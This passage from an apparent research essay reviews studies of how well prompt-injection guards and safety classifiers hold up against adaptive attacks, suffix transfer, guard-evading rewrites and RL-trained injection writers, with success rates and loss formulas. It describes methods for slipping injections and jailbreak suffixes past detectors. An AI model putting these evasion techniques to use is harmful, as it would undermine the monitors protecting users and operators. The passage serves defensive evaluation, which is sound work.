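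This guard is an encoder, like Prompt Guard 2. The context is therefore missing because developers usually don't give it to guards, and changing the architecture wouldn't supply it. Even a guard that knows the user's task may be unable to tell a false request from a genuine one if the user has asked the assistant to deal with whatever the supplier wants.

### Four detectors under adaptive attack

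The most influential evidence for this view comes from a study by Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, released in October 2025 and published at USENIX Security in 2026. The figures below are from the 2025 version. They attacked twelve defences, four of which were detectors placed in front of a target model. Three of these, Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and PIGuard, are fine-tuned BERT-type classifiers. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary.

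The automated attack was the search through rewordings described earlier, but it also received the detector's confidence score and verdict on every attempt. It could make up to 800 attempts in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and a scenario counted as a success if any attempt made the target carry out the attacker's task. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target. The fixed template is a standard injection that comes with AgentDojo.

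| Guard | Success of the fixed template | Success of the search | Median attempts to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI's detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Nasr and colleagues write in their summary that attacks beat the first three guards more than 90% of the time, but in their detailed results the figure for two of them is 90%. For Protect AI's detector, they excluded attack tasks that became impossible because the detector removed the data the attacker wanted.

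Each success in the table required a text that got past the guard and also steered the target. The results show that such texts exist for most scenarios and that a search finds them quickly. Adding a guard raised the median number of attempts from 13 to between 21 and 46, which would do little to deter an attacker.

The choice of target mattered about as much as the choice of guard. With GPT-5 Mini and no guard, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Adding Prompt Guard left that at 75%, Model Armor lowered it to 56% and PIGuard to 49%. PIGuard is the only guard in the table that substantially reduced the search's success on every target, but with it the Gemini assistant completed barely half as many of its users' tasks as it did without a guard. This fits the argument from missing context, which predicts that a guard that blocks more ordinary-looking injections will also block more ordinary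 text.

People also attacked the detectors by hand, in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They typed an injection, watched the assistant's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. Both the participants and the search attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of them, and the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because a crowd has many more independent starts than a single run of the search. The scenarios also covered defences other than detectors.

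The competition is less useful for measuring how much a guard helps. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a guard and 23.8% with the larger Prompt Guard 2, and the rate also rose on four of the other five targets. Prompt Guard can hardly have helped the attackers, so the increases probably reflect differences in their skill or practice between the two groups of submissions.

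Nasr and colleagues think gradient methods such as GCG are still unreliable on language models, and they prefer attacks that work directly on text. A gradient search computes its improvements in a continuous space and then has to convert them back into tokens, which makes it brittle. They used GCG against only one of the twelve defences, a jailbreak defence, and never against the four detectors, so their detector results are not evidence about whether token-level suffixes transfer.

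Nasr and colleagues also conclude that adding more filters doesn't solve the problem, because their attacks still got through when they combined several defences. The detailed results list one detector at a time, so it's unclear from them how much harder a second detector of another design would have made the attack. One of the four targets, Meta SecAlign, is a version of Llama trained to resist injections. With Prompt Guard in front of it, the search still succeeded in 95% of scenarios. They nonetheless regard detectors as worth having against unsophisticated attacks.

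### Adaptive evasion is not transfer

These results show adaptive evasion, because the search tested texts against the guard at every step and kept those that passed. They don't prove that fluent injections pass guards and targets alike. That would require transfer, where a text written to work on the target also passes a guard that wasn't used to write it.

The two can come apart widely. Let $r$ be the share of texts effective against the target that a guard lets through. If an attacker tries $n$ of them independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

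$$1-(1-r)^n$$

If a guard stops nine out of ten effective injections, then $r = 0.1$, and an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting past it. A success rate near 90% over many attempts is therefore compatible with a guard that stops a single attempt nine times out of ten. A search that learns from the guard's scores should do better than independent attempts, so its success rate is even weaker evidence about $r$.

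The results don't isolate the effect of architecture either. Three of the detectors are encoders with similar designs, and Google hasn't disclosed the design of Model Armor. Without a decoder guard trained on the same examples and attacked in the same way, nobody can tell from these figures whether the type of network made the attacks easier or harder.

A defender of the opposing view can reply that an attacker with feedback doesn't need transfer. This seems right to me as a matter of logic, and it applies to any guard. A search that uses only scores and verdicts doesn't use the guard's tokenizer or weights, so it works the same way on a guard of a different architecture. *AutoDojo* (2026), the benchmark behind the adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini, makes the same point about retraining. If a developer trains the guard on the attacks that beat it, the attacker runs the same search against the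 new guard. Feedback defeats other kinds of defence too. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

How widely the reply applies depends on what feedback a real attacker gets. Someone with an account on the same product can see whether an injection works but may never learn the guard's score. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik assumed this kind of attacker, and on AgentDojo their attacks succeeded in 16.0% of cases against Protect AI's detector and 26.7% against PIGuard. The search that used scores reached 90% and 71% on Gemini. The missing scores can explain only part of this gap, because the targets and attack programs also differed, and the adaptive attack did slightly worse than the fixed template even without a guard. If a guard is public, an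 attacker can also run it and compute the scores directly.

Attackers without access to scores can partly make up for it by knowing how the defence works. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* had coding assistants such as Claude Code read the source code of three defences and write injections to get past them, which raised attack success by up to 50–60%. But a stranger who sends one email to an unknown company's assistant, and never learns what happened to it, has neither scores nor code, and so depends entirely on the injection transferring from other systems.

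### Injections written without access to the guard

The fixed template in the table above is a simple test of transfer, because AgentDojo's developers didn't write it for any of these guards. On Gemini, Prompt Guard reduced the template's success rate only from 30% to 26%, while PIGuard reduced it to zero. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik found the same contrast on GPT-4o-mini, where the success rate was 59.6% without a guard, 56.1% with Prompt Guard 2 and zero with PIGuard.

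Both guards are encoders, yet one stopped almost nothing and the other stopped everything, so the difference between an encoder and a decoder can't by itself explain whether this text transfers. Training data is a more likely explanation. The template is public, and PIGuard may well have learned from similar texts. If so, its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle prose it hasn't encountered.

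Biswas's 210 documents are less familiar text, and their injections were fixed without using the guards' scores. The 25% end-to-end success rate against the larger Prompt Guard 2 is therefore direct evidence that fluent injections can transfer, though truncation may explain some of the guard's misses.

Prose optimized against a strong target alone would be a harder test. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian produced suitable emails, which succeeded on four different models, but they ran Meta's guards only on the earlier pairs, which had almost never worked on Sonnet 4.6. Scoring the optimized emails with a few public guards would take very little computing time.

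Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, come closer. They assembled 2,000 injections for each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Some of the injections failed at first, and Gupta and Tembey revised them until the target obeyed, without consulting any detector. Using five methods that read the target's internal activity, they compared the successful injections and the unsuccessful ones with the same 1,000 benign texts.

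PIShield, a classifier trained like a guard to separate clean inputs from injected ones, had an AUROC of 0.898 on unsuccessful injections for Qwen but only 0.637 on successful ones. The figures for Gemma were 0.980 and 0.821. PIShield was worse at distinguishing successful injections from benign text, as we would expect if fluent injections pass both models. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the target's attention moves away from the user's instruction, showed the opposite pattern for Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.691 on unsuccessful injections and 0.949 on successful ones.

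A separate guard has no access to the target's attention, so PIShield is the closer comparison, but it reads the target's own activity and so doesn't have a different architecture from the model it protects. Revised attacks also made up only 53 of the 2,000 injections for Qwen and 234 for Gemma. The rest came from existing collections. An encoder guard that scored the same texts might show the same pattern, or it might catch some of the successful injections for reasons unrelated to the target.

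## The case that evading the guard weakens the attack

Fluent prose can pass a guard and still steer the target, but wording that lowers the guard's score may also make the target less likely to act. Suppose the supplier's email ends with a blunt order to answer in German. The assistant may well obey it, but a guard trained on injected commands has a fair chance of catching it. A remark that the supplier's staff find German easier to read would hardly raise the guard's score, but the assistant may treat it as a fact about the supplier and keep answering in English.

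If evading the guard does conflict with commanding the target, a guard can protect the target while blocking very little, because attackers have to weaken their injections to get past it. The architectures would hardly matter, since the same conflict could arise between any guard that reacts to commands and any target that obeys them, even if both were copies of one model.

### Blunt wording with and without a guard

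*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared two fixed ways of planting an instruction in a document. The direct version adds only the instruction. The combined version surrounds it with well-known tricks, such as telling the model to disregard what came before and faking the end of the user's task. The target was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and success rates were averaged over 13 benchmarks.

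| Guard | Direct | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 85% |
| PIGuard | 27% | 22% |
| Prompt Guard | 30% | 25% |
| DataSentinel | 26% | 12% |

The tricks make attacks much more successful on an unguarded target but less successful behind every guard. Prompt Guard is an encoder and DataSentinel is a language model fine-tuned to detect injections, so this drop doesn't seem to depend on the type of guard. However, the tricks have circulated for years, and the guards' training data probably contain many examples of them. An attacker who starts from unfamiliar prose may not see the same drop.

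### Rewriting 91 injections to suit the guard

Biswas tested the trade-off more directly, by rewording 91 injections, 13 from each of seven categories, to suit a guard and then checking whether they still worked. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was prompted to write four paraphrases of each injection that kept its instruction but read like ordinary document text. For each guard, Biswas chose the lowest-scoring of the five versions, including the original, without considering the target's behaviour, and then ran it on the target, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

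| | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Protect AI's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Guard misses the original | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| Guard misses the chosen version | 98.9% | 86.8% |
| Original works on the unguarded target | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Chosen version works on the unguarded target | 15.4% | 19.8% |
| Chosen version passes the guard and works | 15.4% | 16.5% |

The miss rate rose by 39.6 points for Prompt Guard 2 (95% interval 29.7 to 49.5) and by 22.0 points for Protect AI's detector (14.3 to 30.8). The end-to-end rates in the last row have intervals of 8.8% to 23.1% and 8.8% to 24.2%. Truncation doesn't explain the misses here or in Biswas's larger set of 210 documents, because the longest input with an injected instruction had 206 tokens, well within the guards' limit.

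Prompt Guard 2 caught only one of the 91 rewritten attacks. Shire and Kim count evasion alone as success, so by their measure 99% of these attacks would have succeeded. But only 14 of them worked on the target, compared with 35 of the originals. An attacker who rewrote every injection to get past this guard would have succeeded less than half as often as one who used the originals with no guard in place.

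The losses differed between categories. The counts below follow from the published rates, with 13 injections in each row.

| Category | Original works, no guard | Chosen version passes Protect AI's detector and works | Chosen version passes Prompt Guard 2 and works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with emoji | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Scams and fraud | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Base64 encoding | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Translation | 4 | 1 | 2 |
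| Misinformation | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed text | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Substitution ciphers | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Biswas concludes that the protection is weakest where the attack is strongest, since emoji injections worked every time before rewriting and still worked most often afterwards. This fits the results for Protect AI's detector, where emoji successes fell from 13 to 9 and all other successes combined fell from 22 to 6. For Prompt Guard 2 the pattern is reversed, with emoji successes falling proportionally more (from 13 to 4) than the rest (from 22 to 10). These comparisons are imprecise because each category has only 13 attacks. The interval for the 9 emoji successes runs from 46% to 92%, and Biswas labels the category pattern exploratory.

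### Whether the rewriting paid

Biswas presents the 15.4% and 16.5% as working attacks that the rewriter manufactured. The obvious comparison is with the originals, some of which would have passed the guard and worked without any rewriting. The study doesn't report that rate for these 91 injections, but multiplying the miss rate by the success rate gives an estimate:

$$0.593 \times 0.385 \approx 0.23 \qquad\qquad 0.648 \times 0.385 \approx 0.25$$

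So rewriting for the guard alone may have lowered end-to-end success, from about 23% to 15% for Prompt Guard 2 (roughly 21 attacks to 14) and from about 25% to 16% for Protect AI's detector (roughly 23 attacks to 15).

This arithmetic assumes that the guard's misses and the target's failures are independent. Biswas measured end-to-end success with the same target on the 210 documents, and the results fit that assumption quite well. The measured rates were 23% for Prompt Guard 2 and 29% for Protect AI's detector, and multiplication would have given 24% and 29%. These rates aren't an exact baseline for the 91, because the larger set was slightly easier for the attacker, with 43% of its injections working on the unguarded target. Their intervals, 18% to 29% and 23% to 35%, also overlap with those for the rewritten attacks, so a drop is likely but not certain. Counting how many of the 35 working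 originals each guard missed would settle this, and Biswas's experiment must already have produced the data.

Every emoji injection worked on the target, so the end-to-end rate for that category is the guard's miss rate, with no need to assume that the guard and target fail independently. In the larger set, Protect AI's detector missed 22 of 30 emoji injections (73%) and Prompt Guard 2 missed 16 (53%). After rewriting, the end-to-end rates in the smaller set were 69% against Protect AI's detector and 31% against Prompt Guard 2. There is no sign that rewriting helped even the strongest attacks.

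Why would an attacker lose by evading the guard more often? Let $m$ be the guard's miss rate on the original injections and $s$ their success rate on the target, and let $m'$ and $s'$ be the same rates after rewriting. If the two models fail independently, rewriting pays only when $m's' > ms$, which is the same as

$$\frac{s'}{s} > \frac{m}{m'}$$

For Prompt Guard 2 the right-hand side is 0.60, so the rewritten injections had to keep at least 60% of their strength, but they kept 40%. For Protect AI's detector they had to keep at least 75% and kept 51%.

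The condition is hard to meet here because both guards already missed most of the originals, so evasion could add little. Against a guard that missed only 5% of them, an attacker who could raise the miss rate to 99% would benefit if the rewritten versions kept just over 5% of the originals' strength. Evasion therefore appears to backfire partly because these guards were so weak. The loss of strength is the more general finding, though its cause is less clear.

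### An attacker who also watches the target

The rewriter was not set up to preserve what made an injection work. Biswas calls the resulting success rates a lower bound because the rewriter was a 7-billion-parameter model with one fixed prompt and four attempts.

The experiment also doesn't control for bad paraphrasing. The rewriter was instructed to produce unremarkable prose, so all four of its versions may have been weak attacks, regardless of which one the guard scored lowest. Running a randomly chosen paraphrase on the target would have tested this. If random paraphrases failed as often as the chosen ones, selecting for a low guard score had little to do with the drop in attack success, and a better rewriter might avoid much of that drop.

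An attacker can also send both versions, the original in one email and the rewrite in another, and succeed if either gets past the guard and works. From the estimates above, the combined success rate against Prompt Guard 2 would be between 23%, if the rewrites succeed only where the originals already did, and 38%, if the two never succeed in the same cases. For Protect AI's detector, the range is 25% to 41%.

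An attacker with feedback from both models can search for wording that evades the guard and still works on the target, as Nasr and colleagues' search did. Yin and colleagues also ran TAP, an automated search in which a language model keeps revising the injection. Without a guard, TAP succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 85% for the combined template. Its success rate fell to 37% behind PIGuard and 46% behind Prompt Guard, but it still did better than either template against those guards.

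The result hardest to reconcile with the trade-off comes from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. One version was rewarded only for the target's behaviour, not for avoiding detection. Its injections worked 100% of the time, apparently on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, since the baseline figures match those for that model. Prompt Guard 2 detected 16% of them and Protect AI's detector 17%, which implies that 84% and 83% would have both evaded the guard and succeeded. Biswas tested the same two guards. An LLM judge running on GPT-4o-mini detected 85%.

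The experimenters then added a reward for getting past the judge. Detection fell to zero for the judge and for both encoders, and success on the target fell from 100% to 97%. In this test, the attacker's success rate fell by three percentage points when it evaded three guards, compared with about 20 points for Biswas's rewriter, which evaded one.

The difference probably comes from what each attacker optimized. Biswas selected for the guard's score without selecting for the target's response. The trained attacker's injections had to work against the target throughout, and it found prose that was both effective and inconspicuous. This suggests that many ordinary rewordings weaken the attack when they evade the guard, but some texts evade it and still work, so the guard's protection depends on how hard those texts are to find. They may be harder to find for better-defended targets. An attacker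 trained only on Llama-3.1-8B had no success on GPT-4o, and injections forceful enough for a resistant target might be easier to detect.

### Injections that don't give orders

In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) give good reason to doubt the trade-off's assumption that an attack becomes weaker as it sounds less like a command. They built 90 cases in which an attacker tampers with a decision the agent already has to make. In one, a buyer claims a refund of $1,074.99 although the platform's record authorizes only $899.99. In the evidence, the buyer can either order the agent to issue the larger refund or state that the larger sum is the authorized total.

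Without a defence, attacks that gave an order or set an objective succeeded 15.0% of the time across five target models, compared with 18.6% for attacks that misstated the facts. In the 37 cases where Zhang and colleagues had every type of attack, the gap was wider, at 9.4% and 21.8%. An LLM judge that read the planted text without knowing the user's request flagged 98.9% of the orders but only 66.3% of the false statements. The false statements evaded the judge more often and also succeeded more often, so an attacker who used them would avoid the supposed trade-off between evasion and effectiveness.

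Zhang and colleagues' rewriting experiment is more favourable to the intermediate view. They revised the attacks for up to three rounds to get them past the judge, which lowered its detection rates by about 25 to 40 percentage points, depending on the type of attack. They then tried the revised attacks behind a different filter, which removes suspicious text from tool results before the agent acts on it. The success rate barely changed, going from 1.7% to 2.4% for orders and from 12.2% to 9.8% for false statements. These are averages over four targets, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, that are all far larger than the one Biswas used. But the revised attacks may have kept their full strength and failed only because they didn't fool the second filter, which wasn't used in the revisions.

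One GLM-5 result does fit the idea of conflicting demands. Excluding attacks that misstated facts or reinterpreted what the agent had read, 79 attacks passed GLM-5's filter intact. The agent followed only 3 of them (3.8%), compared with 14.1% of such attacks without a defence. A difference in architecture can't explain this drop, because GLM-5 was both the filter and the agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, however, the attacks that got through worked about as often as they did without a filter.

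### Small targets and small samples

Biswas's experiment is the only one of these that measures the same injections on both models before and after they are rewritten to evade the guard, but it is a weak basis for a general claim. It comes from a single-author preprint and used one rewriter, and its intervals don't reflect how much the results would vary with another set of paraphrases. The target model had 3 billion parameters and no instructions to resist injections.

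A small model may fail to follow a softened instruction that a larger one would understand. Research on jailbreaks suggests a similar pattern, though it measures the quality of a model's answers rather than whether the model follows an instruction. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that jailbreaks often make a model's answers less useful even when they overcome its refusal. According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), earlier measurements of this loss ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, with the largest losses for attacks in which a language model rephrases the request. In that paper's own tests, the loss shrank substantially as the target became more capable.

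If softened injections behave similarly, the protection that Biswas measured would shrink as target models become more capable. But a jailbreak that lowers the quality of an answer differs from an injection that the target doesn't act on, and a capable model may understand a softened instruction and still decline it, as gpt-oss often did with injections written for other models. Running the 91 originals and their paraphrases on a few current models would show which effect is larger.

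## Why optimized suffixes often fail to transfer

A suffix that GCG finds on one model often fails on another. This may be because the suffix is overfitted to one set of weights, in which case it would fail on any other model, whatever its design. Supporters of mixed architectures instead take the failure as a sign that a guard built differently from the target is hard to fool. Testing the suffix on a retrained copy of the same network would distinguish the two explanations. The suffix should still work on the copy if the difference in architecture is what protects the guard, but fail if overfitting is the cause. In the second case, a developer could get much the same protection by fine-tuning any guard privately.

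The evidence favours overfitting, though it is thin and comes mostly from jailbreaks.

### One model, different requests

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* measures both transfer between models and intra-model transfer, in which a suffix made for one request also works on another request to the same model.

Intra-model transfer is a useful baseline because the architecture, tokenizer and weights all stay the same. Suffixes still usually failed to transfer between requests on Llama-3.2-1B, a small chat model from Meta. The experimenters made 100 suffixes for each of 20 harmful requests and tried every suffix on all 20. Only 552 of the 40,000 combinations succeeded. The transfer rate was therefore at most 1.5%, even assuming that no suffix succeeded on its own request.

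Other models are far more susceptible. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) found that suffixes worked on unrelated requests 51.3% of the time on Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B is easy to jailbreak, so some of those requests might have succeeded with no suffix at all. Still, transfer rates between requests can evidently range from about 1% to about 50% with no change of architecture, so a low transfer rate between two models is, by itself, weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

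The Mistral suffixes also worked on other requests about equally often whether GCG had optimized them well or poorly. Zou and colleagues saw success on other models decline late in the optimization. Both results can be true, because a suffix could become more specific to one model's weights and remain just as useful for other requests to that model.

Even with an exact copy of the target model, an attacker planting an injection needs a kind of intra-model transfer, because they write the end of the supplier's email without knowing how the user will word the request or what else the assistant will read. Some token-level injections will fail for that reason alone, whatever guard the application uses.

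### What carries over between chat models

Part of what makes a jailbreak suffix transfer has to do with refusal. Take the vector of activations that a model computes at the last token of a prompt, at one chosen layer. The refusal direction is the average of this vector over $n$ harmful prompts minus its average over $m$ harmless ones:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

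Adding $v$ to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones. A suffix's push is the distance it moves the model away from refusal. If $a$ is the vector for a request alone and $a_s$ the vector for the same request with the suffix,

$$\text{push} = \langle a, v\rangle - \langle a_s, v\rangle$$

So if the first product is 8 and the second is 3, the push is 5.

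*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes* reports that push predicted intra-model transfer on all four chat models tested. With the other measured features at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen-2.5-3B and about 3 on Llama-3.2-1B. Similarity in meaning between two requests predicted very little.

This correlation is partly expected, since a model about to comply will probably show less refusal in its activations, whatever the cause. The experimenters therefore also changed GCG's loss to reward push. The best of six settings raised successes on Llama-3.2-1B from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 (2.1%), and two settings lowered them. Push seems to have a real effect, but optimizing for it doesn't turn a weak suffix into a general one.

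Suffixes optimized on Llama-3.2-1B worked on Qwen much more often than suffixes optimized on Qwen worked on Llama-3.2-1B. A mismatch between tokenizers or network designs would presumably hinder transfer in both directions, so a difference in resistance explains the asymmetry more easily. Llama-3.2-1B is harder to jailbreak, and a suffix strong enough for it may be more than strong enough for Qwen. Fluent injections against web agents showed the same pattern.

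To see whether the way models represent requests explains transfer, Wertheizer and colleagues compared 20 chat models using centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is close to 1 if prompts with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other, and close to 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. Between models of the same family, such as two Llamas, transfer rose steeply with CKA, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between models of different families, the correlation was −0.34. Similarity of representation therefore doesn't explain transfer between models of different families, and an encoder guard differs from its target even more than those models differ from each other.

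Wertheizer and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B to represent harmful requests differently from another chat model. The success rate of jailbreaks transferred from the 20 models fell from 36% to 1.1%, which they regard as evidence that jailbreaks transfer through shared representations. One of their control runs makes this doubtful. Without the part of the training that pushes the representations apart, the success rate fell to zero, even though the two models' representations of harmful requests stayed about twice as similar as with the full training (a CKA of 0.58, compared with 0.28). The rest of the training, which includes teaching the model to refuse, was apparently enough to stop the attacks. The control model also refused far more borderline requests that it should have answered.

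The starting figure of 36% means that more than a third of these suffixes worked on Mistral-7B, although nearly all of them were made on other models, so even jumbled strings don't always fail to transfer.

All these models are decoders trained to refuse. An encoder guard has no refusal to suppress, so there is no particular reason to expect a suffix that pushes the target away from refusal to lower the guard's score. But this difference comes from what the developer trained each model to do, and it would be just as large if the guard were a decoder fine-tuned as a binary classifier. It is also unclear whether suppressing refusal matters for injections, because the target might not refuse a request to forward a delivery schedule even without a suffix.

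### Suffixes made on one guard and tested on others

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of architectures. Leong ran GCG against an encoder, a DeBERTa-v3-base classifier fine-tuned to recognize harmful prompts, and then tested other guards on the results. An attacker targeting an application works in the opposite direction, starting from a decoder target and hoping to get past an encoder guard.

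Of 100 prompts, 49 ended up below DeBERTa's threshold of 0.5, including two that had started there. For each of the 49, Leong measured the disagreement between DeBERTa's score $f_A$ and a second guard's score $f_B$:

$$d(x) = |f_B(x) - f_A(x)|$$

An alarm went off if $d$ exceeded a level that only 5% of clean inputs reached. With Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter decoder, as the second guard, the alarm went off for 37 of the 49 prompts, but for only 6 when random tokens replaced the optimized suffixes.

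Optimized suffixes probably cause more disagreement between DeBERTa and Llama Guard than random tokens do because they fool DeBERTa, not because Llama Guard recognizes them. An optimized suffix sharply lowers DeBERTa's score, while Llama Guard's usually stays high. Random tokens rarely fool DeBERTa, so both guards rate the harmful request as unsafe. Leong tested all six pairings of four guards, and optimized suffixes caused significantly more disagreement than random ones only in the three pairs that included DeBERTa. The suffixes mainly affected DeBERTa, the model Leong had made them for.

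A different architecture gave no visible advantage. Text-Moderation, a guard with the same DeBERTa-v3-base design but different earlier training, flagged 46 of the 49 prompts, nine more than Llama Guard. Adding Llama Guard raised the total to 48. Whether two guards shared an architectural family explained about 1% of the variation in disagreement (p = 0.07), though Leong rightly warns that four models are too few to rule out an effect.

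Leong also counted how often an optimized suffix changed another model's verdict from unsafe to safe:

| Model that received the suffixes | How it differs from the model attacked | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one larger DeBERTa guard | Amount of training | 2 of 28 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Architecture, size, tokenizer and training | 0 of 50 |
| 20 commercial language models, prompted to rate risk | Architecture, size, tokenizer and training | 59 of 980 |

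The first row is the closest to a test on a retrained copy. The models shared a design and differed only in how long Leong had trained them, yet nearly all the suffixes failed. With 28 observations from ten prompts, the true transfer rate could be from about 1% to 24%, and the rate for Llama Guard could be as high as 7%. The figures therefore don't show which difference protects more, but they do show that suffixes can fail to transfer even between models with the same architecture. They come from a single-author preprint whose current version lists nineteen corrections, some to these transfer counts.

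No suffix changed Llama Guard's verdict, but it still failed to flag 12 of the 49 prompts. It had probably rated some of those 12 as safe before the suffix was added. In a smaller set of 22 similar prompts, it scored four below 0.5. Both guards let such a prompt through, even though the suffix never transferred by the usual definition.

### When the guard ignores the suffix

That case is rare with jailbreaks, because most guards recognize a harmful request, but it may be common with injections. Let $g$ be the guard's score for an injection without a suffix, $\delta$ the change in score that the suffix causes, and $t$ the threshold. The text passes if

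$$g + \delta < t$$

If $g$ is high, as it should be for a request to build a weapon, the attacker needs a suffix with a large negative $\delta$, which is the effect transfer experiments look for. If $g$ is already below $t$, the suffix only has to keep the score there, so it can succeed against the target without affecting the guard at all.

In Leong's tests with commercial models, GPT-5.1 flagged 46 of the 49 prompts and GPT-4o-mini flagged 41. But across the 20 models tested, adding the suffix typically changed a model's average score by only about 0.035. The models were reacting almost entirely to the harmful request, not the suffix. When Leong attached suffixes of this kind to 20 harmless prompts, GPT-5.1 flagged none.

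This result is good for catching jailbreaks, since the guard still flags the harmful request and raises no false alarms over a harmless prompt, but it is discouraging for catching injections. The supplier's email asking for a delivery schedule is more like the harmless prompts than the harmful ones. A guard unaffected by the suffix will give the email roughly the same score as its plain text, and Biswas found that Prompt Guard 2 often scores such text near zero.

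The result also casts doubt on the idea that a guard can detect an attack by its jumbled suffix. An encoder trained on such strings may still do so, and GPT-5.1 might have answered differently if Leong had asked about injections rather than safety risk. But even when a suffix fails to transfer, the guard stops the attack only if it would have caught the injection without the suffix or if it flags the suffix itself.

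### Odd strings in real injections

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) tests optimized strings in prompt injections on AgentDojo. It points out that GCG's usual objective, getting the model to open its reply by agreeing, suits this task poorly because an injection usually has to make the assistant call a particular tool with the right parameters.

Results quoted from an earlier thesis support this. On Qwen3-4B, a plain injected instruction succeeded 11.2% of the time, and GCG raised that to 23.0% with full access to the weights. On Gemma3-4B, the rate rose from 6.7% to 20.2%. Random strings didn't help on either model, so the optimization does have some effect. But an attack that fails more than three-quarters of the time on the model it was optimized for will also fail often on a second model, even if the second model's architecture has no effect.

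Chen and colleagues' method, AutoInject, trains a small language model to write strings of up to 30 tokens to append to a readable injection. It doesn't use the target's gradients. Another model compares each new string with the best one so far, so the small model can learn even when every attempt fails.

One family of strings was a nearly meaningless jumble built around a church word. The same strings worked on some tasks for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They may have come from examples that Chen and colleagues put in the small model's prompt.

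It is hard to tell how much these strings contributed. Chen and colleagues describe the readable injection in one place as a direct instruction and in another as a longer message that claims to come from the user. The table, partly calculated from their published rates, gives the number of successes among AgentDojo's 949 combinations of user task and injection for each readable text alone and for the string listed first:

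| Target | Direct instruction alone | Longer message alone | With the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 5 | 224 | 70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 217 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 38 | 192 | 46 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5 | 76 | 14 |
| GPT-5-nano | 15 | 11 | 2 |

Adding the string after the direct instruction helped the attack a lot on Gemini-2.5-Flash and less on the next three models. Adding it after the longer message made the attack worse on all five. On GPT-5-nano, the string did worse than either text alone. So the evidence that these strings transfer is strongest for one model, and it depends on the direct instruction being the right baseline.

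Chen and colleagues also tested the transfer of strings made on GPT-5-nano. On eight combinations from across AgentDojo, these succeeded 10.0% of the time on GPT-5-nano, 48.3% on GPT-4o-mini and 55.8% on Gemini-2.5-Flash. As with Llama and Qwen, the target's resistance seems to have mattered more than its similarity to the source model. However, in a test of a single injection on 16 banking tasks, the success rate on Gemini-2.5-Flash was only 1.7%. GPT-4o-mini also wasn't a wholly new target, because AutoInject had used it to compare strings during training.

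Every target in these tests is a decoder. Only the one from Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a separate guard, because Chen and colleagues reached it through a service that adds Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. With that guard in place, AutoInject succeeded in 12.6% of banking combinations, compared with at most 5.7% for the readable templates. AutoInject also searched against the guarded model, so the result shows adaptive evasion of both models, not whether a string made for Claude alone would have passed.

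### Optimizing on the encoder itself

Encoders have no special resistance to GCG. In Leong's experiment, 20-token suffixes changed DeBERTa's verdict from unsafe to safe on 47 of 100 prompts. The same classifier resisted readable attacks well. GPT-5.1 reworded 30 harmful requests up to 20 times each, using DeBERTa's score as feedback, and got only one request past the classifier. This robustness may not extend to injections with innocent wording.

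An attacker who wants one suffix to fool two models can also optimize on both. Leong tried this with two checkpoints of the larger DeBERTa guard, minimizing the average of their scores. The attack fooled both checkpoints on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had initially rated unsafe. Optimizing on one checkpoint alone fooled both on 1 of 6. Leong notes that the search combined the two models' gradients incorrectly, so a correct implementation might succeed more often.

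Leong didn't try a joint attack on an encoder and a decoder. A difference in architecture could plausibly make this harder if the models also use different tokenizers, though Leong presents this only as a hypothesis. Twenty random DeBERTa tokens become about 35 tokens for Llama Guard, and a token swap that helps against one model may change how the other's tokenizer splits the surrounding text.

A joint attack can also fail because of the attacker's own choice of objective. In another experiment, Leong had the attacker lower the first model's score while avoiding disagreement with the second:

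$$L = f_A + \lambda\,(f_B - f_A)^2$$

Suppose the second model is certain that the prompt is harmful, and $f_B$ stays at 1. Setting the derivative of $L$ with respect to $f_A$ to zero gives

$$f_A = 1 - \frac{1}{2\lambda}$$

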